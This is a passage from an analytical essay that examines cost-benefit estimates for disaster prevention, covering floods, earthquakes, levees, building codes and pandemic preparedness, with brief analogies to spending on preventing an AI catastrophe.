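The people who write these studies often have a stake in the result. Hugenbusch and Neumann report that donors drive almost all the analyses and that the organization running a project usually evaluates it too. Only about a fifth of the sources are scientific articles. An agency has little reason to publish an analysis that condemns its own work. KC reports benefits above costs throughout his 17 cases, which he warns are not a scientific sample. According to an internal World Bank review that Mechler cites, staff often commissioned the cost-benefit analysis after making the main decisions.

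Even honest analysts study projects that someone has already selected. Bogotá, Colombia, identified 710 schools built before 1960 and judged 434 highly vulnerable to earthquakes. According to PreventionWeb, the city couldn't afford to strengthen them all and gave priority to the 201 that passed a cost-benefit test. Anyone who later evaluated those 201 would find that strengthening schools pays, but the finding would not hold for the other 233. Mechler lists a study of schools across Latin America that didn't start from a preselected group. Strengthening them was generally not worth the cost in seven of the ten countries, including Colombia, but it was in Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru, where the work was cheap.

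Bogotá's 201 schools could also have a high average return even if a 202nd would return less than a dollar per dollar spent. Diminishing returns also appear in comparisons between countries. The landslide and avalanche cases in the 2021 review all come from the Swiss and Austrian Alps, where people have long been adding protection, and the best of them returned 2.3 to 1. Hugenbusch and Neumann explain that each further measure there costs more and adds little. Across all hazards, 14 of 25 cases in five rich countries had a low estimate below 2, compared with 7 of 23 in the seven poorest countries.

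A government could find the marginal return by ranking the available measures from the highest ratio to the lowest and funding them in order until the next one's costs exceed its benefits. A working group on the economics of climate adaptation drew up such rankings for several countries. Mechler has two objections. Protective measures interact, so the benefit of raising a house depends on whether there is already an embankment. Ranking the measures also requires a single best estimate for each, which hides how uncertain the estimates are.

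The ranking can miss a lot, as the example of wind-proofing homes on the Caribbean island of St. Lucia shows. The working group's method gave this measure a benefit-cost ratio of only 0.2 to 0.25. In *The Costs and Benefits of Reducing Risk from Natural Hazards*, Hochrainer-Stigler, Kunreuther and colleagues looked at particular types of house in particular places and found ratios of up to 2.7 for some of them.

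### A 32% chance of paying off

Each ratio so far has been an average over all possible outcomes. In *Earthquake Vulnerability Reduction Program in Colombia*, Ghesquiere, Jamin and Mahul (2006) asked instead how likely a $160 million program to strengthen schools, hospitals and fire stations in Bogotá was to save more than it cost.

Ghesquiere and colleagues estimate that the program's benefits average 1.6 times its costs, at a discount rate of 12% over 30 years. The ratio rises to 2.5 when they count the cheap World Bank loan that financed half the work, because the loan lowers the city's costs. The loan doesn't make the buildings any safer. The benefits include about 5,000 lives saved in a 50-year earthquake, valued at $500,000 each. Without the loan, the program would still be worthwhile if its benefits were 30% lower.

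For the structural work alone, with the loan, there is only a 32% chance that savings exceed costs. The chance that they exceed three times the costs is 22%, and the chance that they exceed 17 times the costs is 1%.

These numbers fit together because the model assumes one damaging earthquake every 50 years on average. The chance of at least one in 30 years is then about 45%, so in more than half of all possible futures the work saves nothing. In some of the others the earthquake comes late, when a 12% discount rate has shrunk the savings. A dollar saved in year 20 is worth about 10 cents today. Early and severe earthquakes are uncommon, but they save so much that they lift the average above 1. (In a footnote, Ghesquiere and colleagues describe the ratio as following a bell curve with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.7. That would make the probability about 64%, but a bell curve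 can't describe a project that most often saves nothing.)

Mechler's table includes a second study of public buildings in Bogotá, in which the probability of a ratio above 1 was 73% for health facilities, 44% for schools and 12% for administrative offices.

Ghesquiere and colleagues call the work "economically unviable" with a probability of 68%, but an investment with a 32% chance of paying off can still be a good one. Most people who buy fire insurance never have a fire, and they weren't wrong to buy it. Still, an evaluator who came back after 30 years would probably find no savings, even if the original calculation was sound. The same would be true of money spent to prevent an AI catastrophe that was unlikely to begin with.

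A government's resources determine whether it should consider the odds as well as the average. A large country can rely on the average because it can spread a loss over many taxpayers. Ghesquiere and colleagues doubt that Bogotá can, since its tax base may be too small and it may be unable to borrow enough after an earthquake. For such a city, protection whose benefits come in the worst years is worth more than its average ratio suggests.

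### Rarer hazards, lower returns

Mechler expects the return on prevention to fall as the hazard becomes rarer, which is the pattern that matters most for AI. The town's flood wall, for example, returns $4.10 per dollar when the flood comes once in 100 years, but would return about 80 cents if a flood of the same size came once in 500 years.

Rarer disasters are usually larger, so the return on a measure falls with rarity only if the losses it prevents grow more slowly than the probability shrinks. Estimates for Bogotá show both possibilities. A 100-year earthquake would cost the city about $5 billion and a 200-year earthquake more than $25 billion, so the loss grows about fivefold while the probability halves. A 500-year earthquake would cost more than $47 billion, so from the 200-year to the 500-year earthquake the loss nearly doubles while the probability falls by 60%.

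The savings from strengthening the city's public buildings grow even more slowly. In a 100-year earthquake, strengthening would reduce the damage from 6.1% of the buildings' value to 2.2%, and in a 500-year earthquake from 9.2% to 3.8%. The 500-year earthquake is one-fifth as likely, but strengthening saves only about 40% more when it happens.

Mechler adds that the cost of prevention often rises disproportionately with the severity of the event. He therefore considers prevention most suitable for fairly frequent, moderate losses, and insurance and similar arrangements more suitable for rarer ones. He observes that beyond a return period of about 500 years, most individuals and governments find both too expensive and do little planning. He doesn't support this with a calculation. The lack of planning might be a sensible way to save money, or it might be the neglect people mean when they complain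 that societies spend too little on prevention.

The reviews partly support the general pattern. Floods have the highest average in Mechler's table, and earthquakes ranked lowest in the 2021 review, with nine of the eleven cases close to 1 or at least partly below it. But Mechler's earthquake average is slightly above his average for wind, and in the 2019 American study modern building codes returned 12 to 1 for earthquakes and 6 to 1 for river floods. A cheap measure can pay off against a rare hazard, as the schools in Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru also suggest.

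If an AI catastrophe had a yearly probability well below 1 in 500, it would fall in the range where Mechler finds little prevention and the reviewers have almost no cases. People who think the danger is much greater would reject that premise. Bogotá's losses level off partly because a city can lose only what is in it, but an event that killed billions of people could be so much larger than any flood that the expected loss stayed high even at a tiny probability. The average of four can't settle how likely an AI catastrophe is or whether its size would make up for a low probability, because more than half of the average comes from floods, which recur often and do limited damage.

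### The reviewers' reply

The reviewers know about these weaknesses and still conclude that prevention usually pays. Mechler calls the economic case strong, but warns that his average is suited to broad advocacy and that any real estimate depends on the particular project. Hugenbusch and Neumann point out that 139 of their 157 cases had ratios above 1. An earlier edition of their review had 102 out of 117, so 37 of the 40 cases they added also had ratios above 1, even though recent ratios are lower. Better methods seem to have reduced the size of the return more than the share of projects that pay. Since the same organizations often run and evaluate the projects, 89% is probably still too high for prevention in general.

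Reviewers also argue that governments can get good returns without building anything. *Disaster Mitigation is Cost Effective* (2013), a briefing in the World Bank's online library, lists land-use planning, warning systems and changes households make themselves among the measures that tend to have the highest returns. In the 2021 review, only 3 of the 60 cases of this kind had any estimates below 1. Some of these measures are useful even if no disaster comes. Mangroves, for example, shelter wildlife and slow erosion. Hugenbusch and Neumann recommend such projects where the hazard is very uncertain.

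The evidence for these softer measures is weaker than the count suggests. The count includes the early warning study with the ratio of 559, and in the 2005 American study, grants for planning and similar work had lower ratios than physical projects for both floods (1.3 compared with 5.1) and wind (1.7 compared with 4.7). Mechler doubts that cost-benefit analysis suits softer measures, because analysts can measure the damage a dike prevents far more easily than the effect of training or education. For such cases he suggests other methods, including robust decision-making, which looks for a choice with tolerable results under many assumptions instead of the best results under one set. Most AI safety spending goes to research, testing and rules, which resemble training and planning more than dikes.

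## Statistical studies of what past disaster spending achieved

Statistical studies use past losses to test whether damage was lower in places that spent more on protection, or in the years after they did. Nobody can observe what a county would have lost without its levee, so researchers use other counties, or the same county in other years, for comparison. The results capture things that engineers' models of future savings tend to miss, such as poor maintenance, but they are only as good as the comparison. The method needs disasters that recur in many places, so researchers cannot use it for an AI catastrophe.

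### Healy and Malhotra's fifteen dollars

The $15 per dollar on the United Nations list comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009), which matched federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results for almost all of the 3,141 counties in the United States. The spending records run from 1985 to 2004 and identify each program, so Healy and Malhotra could separate relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from what they call preparedness. That category includes prevention, such as flood-control works and grants for protecting buildings, but also training and emergency planning. The damage records cover property and crops but not deaths.

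They then estimated an equation of this form:

Damage = county effect + year effect + b × preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles + effects of relief and earlier damage

Damage is the total for the three years before a presidential election. Both damage and spending are measured as logarithms of dollars per person, so b is roughly the percentage change in damage when spending rises by 1%. The county effect controls for lasting differences between counties, such as the Florida coast's exposure to hurricanes, and the year effect controls for changes that affected the whole country. The estimate therefore depends on whether a county's damage fell below its usual level after it received more money than usual.

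Healy and Malhotra controlled for earlier damage because grants often follow a disaster. A county that has just had its worst flood in decades will probably lose less in the next few years whether or not it gets a grant, so a study without this control would wrongly credit the grant with the improvement. With the controls, the estimated reduction in damage from 1% more spending shrank from 0.134% to 0.105%.

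To convert this percentage into dollars, they took 0.105% of the average damage in the 1996, 2000 and 2004 election cycles, $47 billion, which gives a saving of $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over the two previous cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% more would have cost $6.7 million. Each extra dollar would therefore have saved $7.37 within a single election cycle. To count later savings, they assumed that protective works lose 6% of their value each year and that money earns 4%. Each cycle's saving is then worth about two-thirds of the one before, and the later savings total about $15 per dollar spent.

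### What the fifteen dollars depend on

Allowing for sampling error, b could plausibly lie between about −0.02 and −0.19, which gives $3 to $27 per dollar by the same arithmetic. About $7 of the $15 comes from savings more than two election cycles after the spending. The regression did not measure those savings; they are calculated from the assumed rate of wear.

A few large disasters strongly influence the estimated savings. Using only the damage from the 1996 cycle, which totaled $61.8 billion and included the Northridge earthquake, a dollar of spending would save about $20. Using only the $32.4 billion of damage from the 2004 cycle, it would save about $11. The regression gives a small rural county the same weight as Los Angeles County, so most of its evidence comes from ordinary storms and floods. Converting the result to dollars assumes that spending cuts damage from the largest disasters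 by the same percentage.

The return also depends on which counties get the money. Healy and Malhotra applied the 0.105% to the whole country's damage, but only about 35% of counties received any preparedness spending in a typical cycle, and raising a budget of zero by 1% prevents no damage. If the counties with money suffered half of the national damage, the return would be about $7.50, not $15.

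The $15 figure is a poor guide to the value of spending that only improves disaster response. Healy and Malhotra looked separately at that kind of spending, such as training for firefighters, and found no measurable reduction in damage. Training may still save lives, which their data don't include. They also acknowledge that $15 is an average, and that the best project not yet funded would probably return somewhat less.

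### Comparing counties that spend more with counties that spend less

Counties that spend more on protection differ from others in ways that can bias estimates of its effect in either direction. A high-risk county has more reason to spend and also suffers more damage, which makes spending look less effective than it is. A county that has just had a disaster attracts grants, and its losses then fall back toward normal regardless, so the spending gets too much credit. Wealthy counties may also have more private protection or stricter rules, and a researcher could mistake the resulting lower losses for an effect of public spending.

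Petkov (2021) tried to deal with this in *Public Investment in Hazard Mitigation* by comparing each county only with others in the same state that had similar income, population and weather risk. The data covered 904 coastal counties from 2000 to 2020, and a machine-learning model used past disasters, flood zones and housing to estimate each county's risk. Petkov found that a dollar of public spending saved $1.13 over the next five years and close to $3 over 20 years. The 20-year figure is about a fifth of Healy and Malhotra's $15 and not far below the engineers' ratios for federal grants.

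The choice of comparison group changed the result considerably. The five-year saving was only 83 cents when Petkov compared counties with all others in their state, and 60 cents in one version that matched them on risk alone. Some of the detailed results are hard to believe. In the riskiest counties, high spending did not reduce losses, yet a medium level of federal grants there appeared to save $57 per dollar.

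Petkov also avoided the damage database that Healy and Malhotra used. When that database has no local figures, it splits a regional loss evenly among counties, though Healy and Malhotra split such losses by population instead. Either method assigns some of the neighbors' losses to a well-protected county, which would hide part of the benefit of protection.

Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber (2017) estimated in *The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses* that 1% more FEMA spending on risk reduction and warning cut hurricane damage by 0.21%, while 1% more on recovery cut it by 0.12%. An early version by Davlasheridze (2013) covered 864 counties along the Atlantic basin from 1989 to 2009. Recovery budgets are much larger, so the advantage of prevention per dollar is greater than these percentages suggest. Petkov puts the return in the 2017 study at $1.15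 per dollar, but that figure compares a single year's losses with all spending since the program began. Savings in later years could raise it, so it isn't directly comparable with the $15.

Returns in a single place can be much lower. Petkov cites research on Harvey Cedars, New Jersey, where a $261 million dune system saved only about 20 cents per dollar spent during Hurricane Sandy, a storm expected there about once in 700 years. The dunes may save more in later storms.

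### Florida houses before and after the 2001 code

Building codes allow a cleaner comparison, because the rules change on a known date and similar houses are built before and after it. Florida adopted a much stricter code in 2001 in response to Hurricane Andrew. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) uses ten years of insurance payments to compare wind losses in houses built before and after the change. The researchers report in The Regulatory Review's *Building for Disaster* that the newer houses suffered 53% less damage, or 72% less when they also accounted for the newer houses' lower rate of claims.

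Simmons and colleagues calculate that Florida's statewide building code saves $6 for each dollar it adds to building costs and pays for itself in about eight years. An earlier version of *Economic effectiveness of implementing a statewide building code* gave $5 and ten years. Both estimates count only damage to homes. If the 2019 engineering study had also counted only property, its ratio of 10 to 1 for modern wind codes would have been between 5 and 6, close to the Florida estimates from insurers' records.

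The two ratios cover different areas and different changes to the code, so they may match partly by chance. Seven major hurricanes hit Florida in 2004 and 2005 (Wharton 2019), and the savings would have been smaller in a quieter decade. Newer houses also have newer roofs, which could explain part of the difference between them and older houses.

Insurance records also provide some evidence on softer measures, such as warnings and public information, that reviewers of case studies found hard to assess. Cano-Pecharroman and Hahn (2026), in *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation*, studied communities in a federal program that scores them on 19 flood-management activities. They used a generative AI model to estimate how flood claims vary with each activity, given a community's rainfall, flood risk and social makeup. In metropolitan areas, levees saved up to $20,000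 per policyholder. Flood warning and response saved nearly $10,000, and one-to-one advice to residents saved about as much as large engineering works. Flood information on websites and in libraries had little effect. The paper does not compare these savings with costs. Its result for warnings comes from only 26 communities around Lincoln, Nebraska, and Sacramento, California.

They also found that buying and removing flood-prone houses did not reduce losses in metropolitan areas, although these purchases account for most of the engineers' high benefit-cost ratio for flood grants. However, an average per policyholder leaves out the losses prevented by removing a house, because there are no more claims on that house.

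### Building behind levees

Protection can attract more people into the danger zone. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas that had none. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used about 70 years of land-use data to study thousands of American levee systems. After a levee was built, towns grew faster on the protected flood plain than in the surrounding county, though legislation seems to have gradually reversed this.

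In the flood wall example, a 100-year flood still costs the protected town $40 million. If the property behind the wall tripled, the same flood would cost $120 million. Compared with the original, unprotected town, the wall would then save $80 million instead of $160 million, and the ratio at a 3% discount rate would fall from 4.1 to 2.1. These figures leave out whatever people gain from living by the river.

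Kydland and Prescott argued in 1977 that people build on flood plains because they know the government will protect them once they are there. Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, applied this idea to the levees built after the Flood Control Act of 1936. In their simulations, a government that cannot commit to a long-term plan builds a larger levee system and draws three to four times as many people into the flood plain as one that can. The historical data are less clear. House prices rose behind the levees, but population density rose or fell depending on the comparison Ouazad and Kahn used.

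Levees also push water onto other people's land. Bradt and Aldy (2025), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, found that levees raise the value of protected homes by 3% to 4% and lower that of nearby homes by 1% to 5%. Aldy (2023), presenting an earlier version, reported that the gains to residential property did not exceed the cost of construction. A study that compares protected homes with nearby ones will overstate the benefit, because the levee has made the nearby homes worse off. According to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, the levees in one district on the Mississippi prevented $51 million of damage a year but increased the risk for a third of the homes they enclosed.

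Ostriker and Russo (2022), in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, estimate that Florida's floodplain rules cut expected flood damage by 60% because they discouraged building in risky areas and led builders to elevate more new houses.

County damage records include losses to newly built houses, so statistical studies can capture growth in the property at risk, which models with a fixed number of buildings leave out. But the studies have to follow a county for long enough. Healy and Malhotra related damage to spending over the previous two election cycles, about eight years, and their allowance for wear does not cover this growth.

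### Relief wins votes, prevention does not

Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness to find out whether voters reward it. They found that when federal relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000 of relief. Only payments directly to individuals had this effect. Preparedness spending did not detectably increase the party's vote, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term.

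Federal budgets followed the same pattern, with about $3 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness. Healy and Malhotra conclude that "voters seem interested only in the cure" and that politicians therefore neglect prevention. They calculate that spending one more dollar per American on preparedness in the 2000 cycle would have cost $291 million and brought a net gain of about $4 billion, assuming that the additional spending earned the average return. Their paper is the main statistical source for the lesson that societies spend too little on prevention.

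However, voters can't reward spending they never hear about, so a lack of votes doesn't prove a lack of support. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked Americans about prevention in large national surveys. Most wanted more spending on it even if that meant higher taxes or less money for relief and other programs, and they favored candidates who provided prevention over those who provided relief. Many respondents brought up prevention before the survey mentioned it. Actual ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that people mainly hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

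People can support spending in a survey without paying for it, and their support can fade. Healy and Malhotra cite polls from New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern, though the two polls asked somewhat different questions. Petkov mentions a study in which the city's residents valued a levee against the strongest hurricanes at less than $200 million, while building it would have cost $10 billion.

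Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that patience and information about what a measure costs and achieves made people more willing to pay for preparedness, but living through a disaster did not. They asked about a dam that would save $20 million in a flood expected every ten years, at a randomly chosen price of $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Even at the highest price, the dam would on average repay its cost in seven years. Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain opposition to such spending, but Gilens and colleagues point out that over 60% of respondents supported the dam. Asked to divide a budget between preparedness and relief, the median respondent gave preparedness 48%. From 1985 to 2010, the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

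Governments don't neglect every kind of prevention. Healy and Malhotra give the example of airport security after September 11, which was highly visible and responded to a recent attack. Counting only federal spending also overstates the neglect of natural hazards, since Petkov found that coastal counties pay for about half of public spending on protection.

Good projects that nobody has funded would be better evidence of underspending. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, testified in 2026 that repeatedly flooded properties still without protection make up about 2.5% of federal flood insurance policies. Properties with two or more losses have received 48% of the money the program has paid in claims.

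## Estimates of the return on preventing and preparing for pandemics

Researchers can compare counties that a storm struck with counties it missed. A pandemic reaches almost every country, so they can't compare a world that prepared with one that didn't. Still, of the hazards with a record of losses, pandemics most resemble an AI catastrophe. They are rare, global and partly man-made, and a few of them account for most of the deaths. *Pandemic Risk* (Jonas 2013), a background paper for the World Bank, describes the germ as a natural hazard and the pandemic as a largely man-made disaster, because its course depends on how people keep livestock, how quickly health services stop an outbreak and how the public reacts. It attributes about 60% of the cost of a flu pandemic to people's efforts to avoid infection.

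Analysts have estimated the return on stockpiling drugs, stopping outbreaks where they start and building vaccine factories in advance. They can draw on records of past epidemics to estimate the probability of a pandemic and the loss it would cause, but they rely much more on assumptions to estimate how effective these measures would be.

### Drug stockpiles

*Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* (Balicer, Huerta and colleagues, 2005) examined whether Israel should stockpile the antiviral drug oseltamivir. The 20th century had three flu pandemics, so the study assumed a 3% chance of one each year. Without the drug, a pandemic would make a quarter of Israelis ill, kill about 2,900 and cost the economy $523 million, mostly in lost workdays. For the cost of the drug, the study used the manufacturer's price for bulk powder that keeps for ten years. Earlier studies of ordinary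 flu suggested that patients treated within two days recover a day sooner and are hospitalized 59% less often.

| Use of the drug | Return per dollar | If the drug worked half as well |
|---|---|---|
| Treating high-risk patients only | 3.68 | 1.84 |
| Treating patients and protecting their close contacts | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| Treating all patients | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| Protecting the whole population for 50 days | 0.38 | 0.19 |
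| Protecting all high-risk people for 50 days | 0.37 | 0.19 |

For the same pandemic, the return varies tenfold with how doctors use the drug. In their conclusion, Balicer and colleagues quote only the best result, "$3.68 per $1 invested." That is the return to the economy as a whole. The health service would get back only 30 cents per dollar from treating all patients, because nearly 90% of the benefit is workdays saved.

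These ratios leave out deaths, since nobody had measured whether the drug prevents them. Balicer and colleagues calculate that counting lives would make the ratios about six times as high, assuming the drug reduces deaths in the same proportion as other losses. Twelve years later, *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions* (2017) still found no conclusive evidence from randomized trials that drugs of this type save lives. It estimates a net benefit of £444 million for the United Kingdom, using observational data adjusted for bias.

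Balicer and colleagues also report that stockpiling returns more than it costs, even on their least favorable assumptions, if pandemics come more often than once in 80 years. That claim looks too optimistic for treating all patients. The return of 2.44 on that strategy assumes a 3% yearly chance of a pandemic, and it would fall to 1 at a 1.2% chance, or once in 81 years, even with the other assumptions unchanged.

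As with the earthquake work in Bogotá, money spent on a stockpile will most likely save nothing. If the chance of a pandemic is 3% a year, a stockpile that keeps for ten years has about a 26% chance of being needed before it expires. Siddiqui and Edmunds (2008), in *Cost-effectiveness of Antiviral Stockpiling and Near-Patient Testing for Potential Influenza Pandemic*, warn that replacing expired drugs may be a significant cost, but still find it worthwhile for the UK to store enough for every patient.

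### Counting epidemics since 1600

Three pandemics in a century are too few to estimate how often a very severe one occurs. Going back further adds cases, but antibiotics and hospitals have since changed the likelihood of a severe pandemic. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) deals with this by using a method from Marani and colleagues (2021), which estimates the relative frequency of small and large epidemics from the long historical record and the overall rate of epidemics from recent years.

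Marani's team listed 476 epidemics since 1600, of which 271 have figures for both deaths and duration. They measured each one's intensity in deaths per thousand people worldwide per year and found that the proportion of small to large epidemics had been fairly stable for four centuries. According to the curve they fitted to this pattern, an epidemic has about a 2.7% chance of being at least as intense as Covid-19, which killed 0.32 people per thousand per year. Seven of the 20 most recent years in the data had a detectable epidemic. Multiplying 2.7% by 7/20 gives a yearly chance of just under 1%, or one such pandemic every 105 years on average.

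The method assumes that the proportion stays the same. It overstates the danger if modern medicine stops large epidemics more effectively than small ones, and understates it if air travel and crowded cities help a local outbreak become a global one.

The same curve explains why the expected loss depends so heavily on the largest events. An epidemic at least twice as deadly is only about 40% less likely, so larger epidemics contribute more to the expected loss than smaller ones. On Glennerster and colleagues' figures, pandemics at least as intense as Covid-19 account for nearly nine-tenths of expected deaths. For the rarest earthquakes in Bogotá, by contrast, losses grew more slowly than the probability shrank.

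The estimate therefore depends on where the curve is cut off. Glennerster and colleagues cut it off at 100 million deaths in three years, the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu. With that limit, they expect pandemics to cost the world $712 billion a year. (Their earlier slides, *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), gave $800 billion.) Halving the limit reduces the loss to $494 billion. Raising it to human extinction increases the loss to $1,486 billion, and the whole increase comes from events worse than any on record.

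Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022), in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, used a shorter list of 29 new viruses of animal origin that have each killed at least ten people since 1918. They expect such viruses to kill 3.3 million people a year on average at today's population. The estimate falls to 0.4 million without the 1918 flu. That pandemic's death toll, scaled to today's population, is about 213 million, nearly 90% of all the deaths on the list.

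*Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) criticizes this estimate because the 1918 flu struck before antibiotics existed, and because HIV, the second-largest killer on the list, spread over decades rather than in a sudden outbreak. Bernstein and colleagues had already argued that leaving out the worst event leads policymakers to neglect catastrophes. They are right that a forecast can't ignore 1918, but averaging in its full death rate assumes that a similar virus would kill the same share of people today. Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of $712 billion implies about 240,000 deaths a year, one-fourteenth of Bernstein and colleagues' figure.

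### Stopping outbreaks at their source

Dobson, Pimm and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention*, proposed a program to keep animal viruses from reaching people. It would halve deforestation, monitor the wildlife trade, look for new viruses and detect outbreaks early. In the main calculation it costs $30.7 billion a year, including $19.4 billion to end the wild meat trade in China. Dobson and colleagues set the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 at 1% and the loss at $11.5 trillion, about half from lost output and half from deaths.

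The paper calculates the break-even reduction in the chance of a pandemic, rather than estimating how much the program would lower it. Dividing the $30.7 billion cost by $11.5 trillion in damage gives 0.27 percentage points, so the program pays for itself if it cuts the 1% chance by about 27%. Under other assumptions, the break-even reduction ranges from 12% to 76%. A program that halved the chance would return $1.87 per dollar, and one that cut it by a quarter would return 94 cents.

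This calculation understates the loss because Dobson and colleagues, writing in July 2020, counted about 590,000 deaths at $10 million each. Glennerster and colleagues later used 21 million deaths and $13.8 trillion of lost output. At their worldwide value of $1.3 million per life, the total loss is about $41 trillion, and the break-even reduction falls to about 7%.

Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a similar program would cost about $20 billion a year, which they say is a twentieth of the value of the lives lost at $107,000 each, the lowest value they consider. That comparison counts every death, as if the program would prevent them all. At the same value per life, halving the risk would return about 9 to 1, and cutting it by a quarter would return about 4 to 1. If the 1918 flu is excluded, halving the risk would return about 1 to 1. They also write that a 1% reduction would justify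 the program, but even with lost income added, this is true only if a life is worth roughly $550,000 or more.

The World Bank's figures also depend on how much prevention achieves. Jonas multiplied a 1% yearly chance of a severe flu pandemic by a loss of $3 trillion to get $30 billion a year, and reported that bringing veterinary and health services up to international standards would cost a tenth of that. The implied return of 10 to 1 assumes that those services would stop every pandemic. If they stopped half, the return would be 5 to 1. A World Bank (2021) brief puts the cost at $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and gives an 86% annual rate of return for "success in preventing the onset of pandemics." A World Bank (2022) web page gives the return on preventive actions as "up to 86 percent" without that condition. An annual rate of return also isn't a benefit-cost ratio, so the 86% can't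 be compared directly with 4 to 1.

The World Bank's *Putting Pandemics Behind Us* (2022) covers more kinds of prevention, including farm hygiene and forests, at a cost of $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the cost of responding to Covid-19 in 2020. The World Bank (2022) press release compares the prevention cost with the cost of managing pandemics, which Down To Earth's *Prevention better than cure* reports as $30.1 billion a year. The resulting ratio of about 3 to 1 would be a benefit-cost ratio only if prevention eliminated the cost of managing pandemics.

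Estimates of the expected yearly loss differ enormously.

| Source | Expected loss per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas | $30 billion | Economic losses from severe flu |
| World Bank | $490 billion | 0.6% of world income |
| Glennerster and colleagues | $712 billion | Deaths, lost output and lost schooling |
| Glennerster and colleagues, no limit on size | $1,486 billion | The same |
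| Bernstein and colleagues | $350 billion to $21 trillion | Deaths only |
| Bernstein and colleagues, without the 1918 flu | $40 billion to $2.6 trillion | Deaths only |

The estimates vary partly because they count different things and value a life differently, and partly because of the largest events. Confusion also adds to the spread. The World Bank treats 0.6% of world income as the loss per year, while Bernstein and colleagues, who add lost income separately, treat it as the loss per outbreak.

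Investment cases published in 2026 repeat some of these problems. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, 2026) asks for $2.3 billion a year for veterinary services and notes that this is less than 0.05% of what Covid-19 cost the world economy in a single year. The comparison suggests a return of 2,000 to 1. If such a pandemic had a 1% chance of happening each year, the return would be about 20 to 1, and only if better veterinary services prevented every such pandemic.

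*Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* ranks prevention at source as the measure with the highest return, at 10 or 11 to 1, ahead of surveillance (4 to 6), vaccine research (2 to 5) and rapid response (2 to 3). The ratio for prevention comes from an estimate that spending $3 billion a year would save $37 billion. The same passage puts the cost of prevention at $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion, although probably for a broader program. It also attributes the World Bank's figures to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

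The UK practitioner also drew on a calculation of this kind for the 10 to 1 ratio for disaster preparedness. In a report, McKinsey proposed spending $285 billion to $430 billion over ten years. The practitioner compared this with the damage from a pandemic costing $16 trillion every 50 years and got a ratio of about 9 to 1, but called it an upper limit because the spending would prevent only part of the damage. If it prevented half, the ratio would be 4.5 to 1.

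There is little direct evidence on how well prevention at source works. *Assessing Evidence to Guide Primary Prevention of Pathogen X* (Holmes, Vora and colleagues, 2026) explains that pandemics are rare, so there are few observations of a pandemic virus first infecting a person. The paper considers whether lessons can be drawn instead from the many other animal viruses that often infect people but then spread poorly. Using minor AI incidents to judge safeguards against a catastrophe requires a similar extrapolation.

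Some of the people making these estimates also have a stake in the spending. Peter Daszak, who co-wrote both Dobson's and Bernstein's papers, was on the board of the Global Virome Project. Bernstein and colleagues use the project's proposed budget as their cost of discovering new viruses.

### Vaccine factories built in advance

About two years passed between the detection of Covid-19 and the production of enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population. Most of the delay came from expanding production, not from developing or approving the vaccines. Glennerster and colleagues therefore propose building factories and stockpiling supplies before the next pandemic, for $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. The world could then vaccinate 70% of its people within six months.

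Glennerster and colleagues assume that without the program, governments would still rush to build capacity once a pandemic began and would still order vaccines before regulators approved them. The program's benefit is reaching the 70% target about seven months earlier. They count only the next pandemic at least half as intense as Covid-19 and discount at 4%.

They assume an 80% chance that at least one vaccine succeeds, that 30% of the capacity turns out to be immediately usable for a successful vaccine, and that vaccines can prevent half of the harm. They use half to allow for better treatments, vaccine refusal and similar factors. On these assumptions, the program brings $539 billion more in benefits than waiting and costs $35 billion more, a return of about 15 to 1. If vaccines prevented a quarter of the harm instead of half, the return would be about 8 to 1.

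The $35 billion is lower than the $60 billion initial outlay because the factories could make other vaccines between pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues assume that rent from drug companies would recover 70% of the cost. By their formula, without any rent the program would cost about $140 billion more than waiting. The return would fall to about 4 to 1, but the net gain would still be about $400 billion. How an analyst treats income that offsets the cost can thus affect the ratio much more than the net benefit.

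They also calculated the gain from smaller and larger programs, which makes it possible to see what the next dollar would do.

| Yearly capacity | Initial cost | Net gain over waiting | Net gain per extra initial dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion courses | $30 billion | $303 billion | $10 |
| 24 billion courses | $60 billion | $504 billion | $7 |
| 45 billion courses | $113 billion | $705 billion | $4 |

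Returns diminish as spending rises, but even the largest program is far from the size at which an extra dollar would lose money. Glennerster and colleagues found that the main program would do worse than waiting only if the chance of a pandemic were 20 times lower than they assumed, or if vaccines prevented 3% of the harm instead of 50%. No other estimate of pandemic returns leaves as much room for error, partly because past vaccines have shown that vaccination can work.

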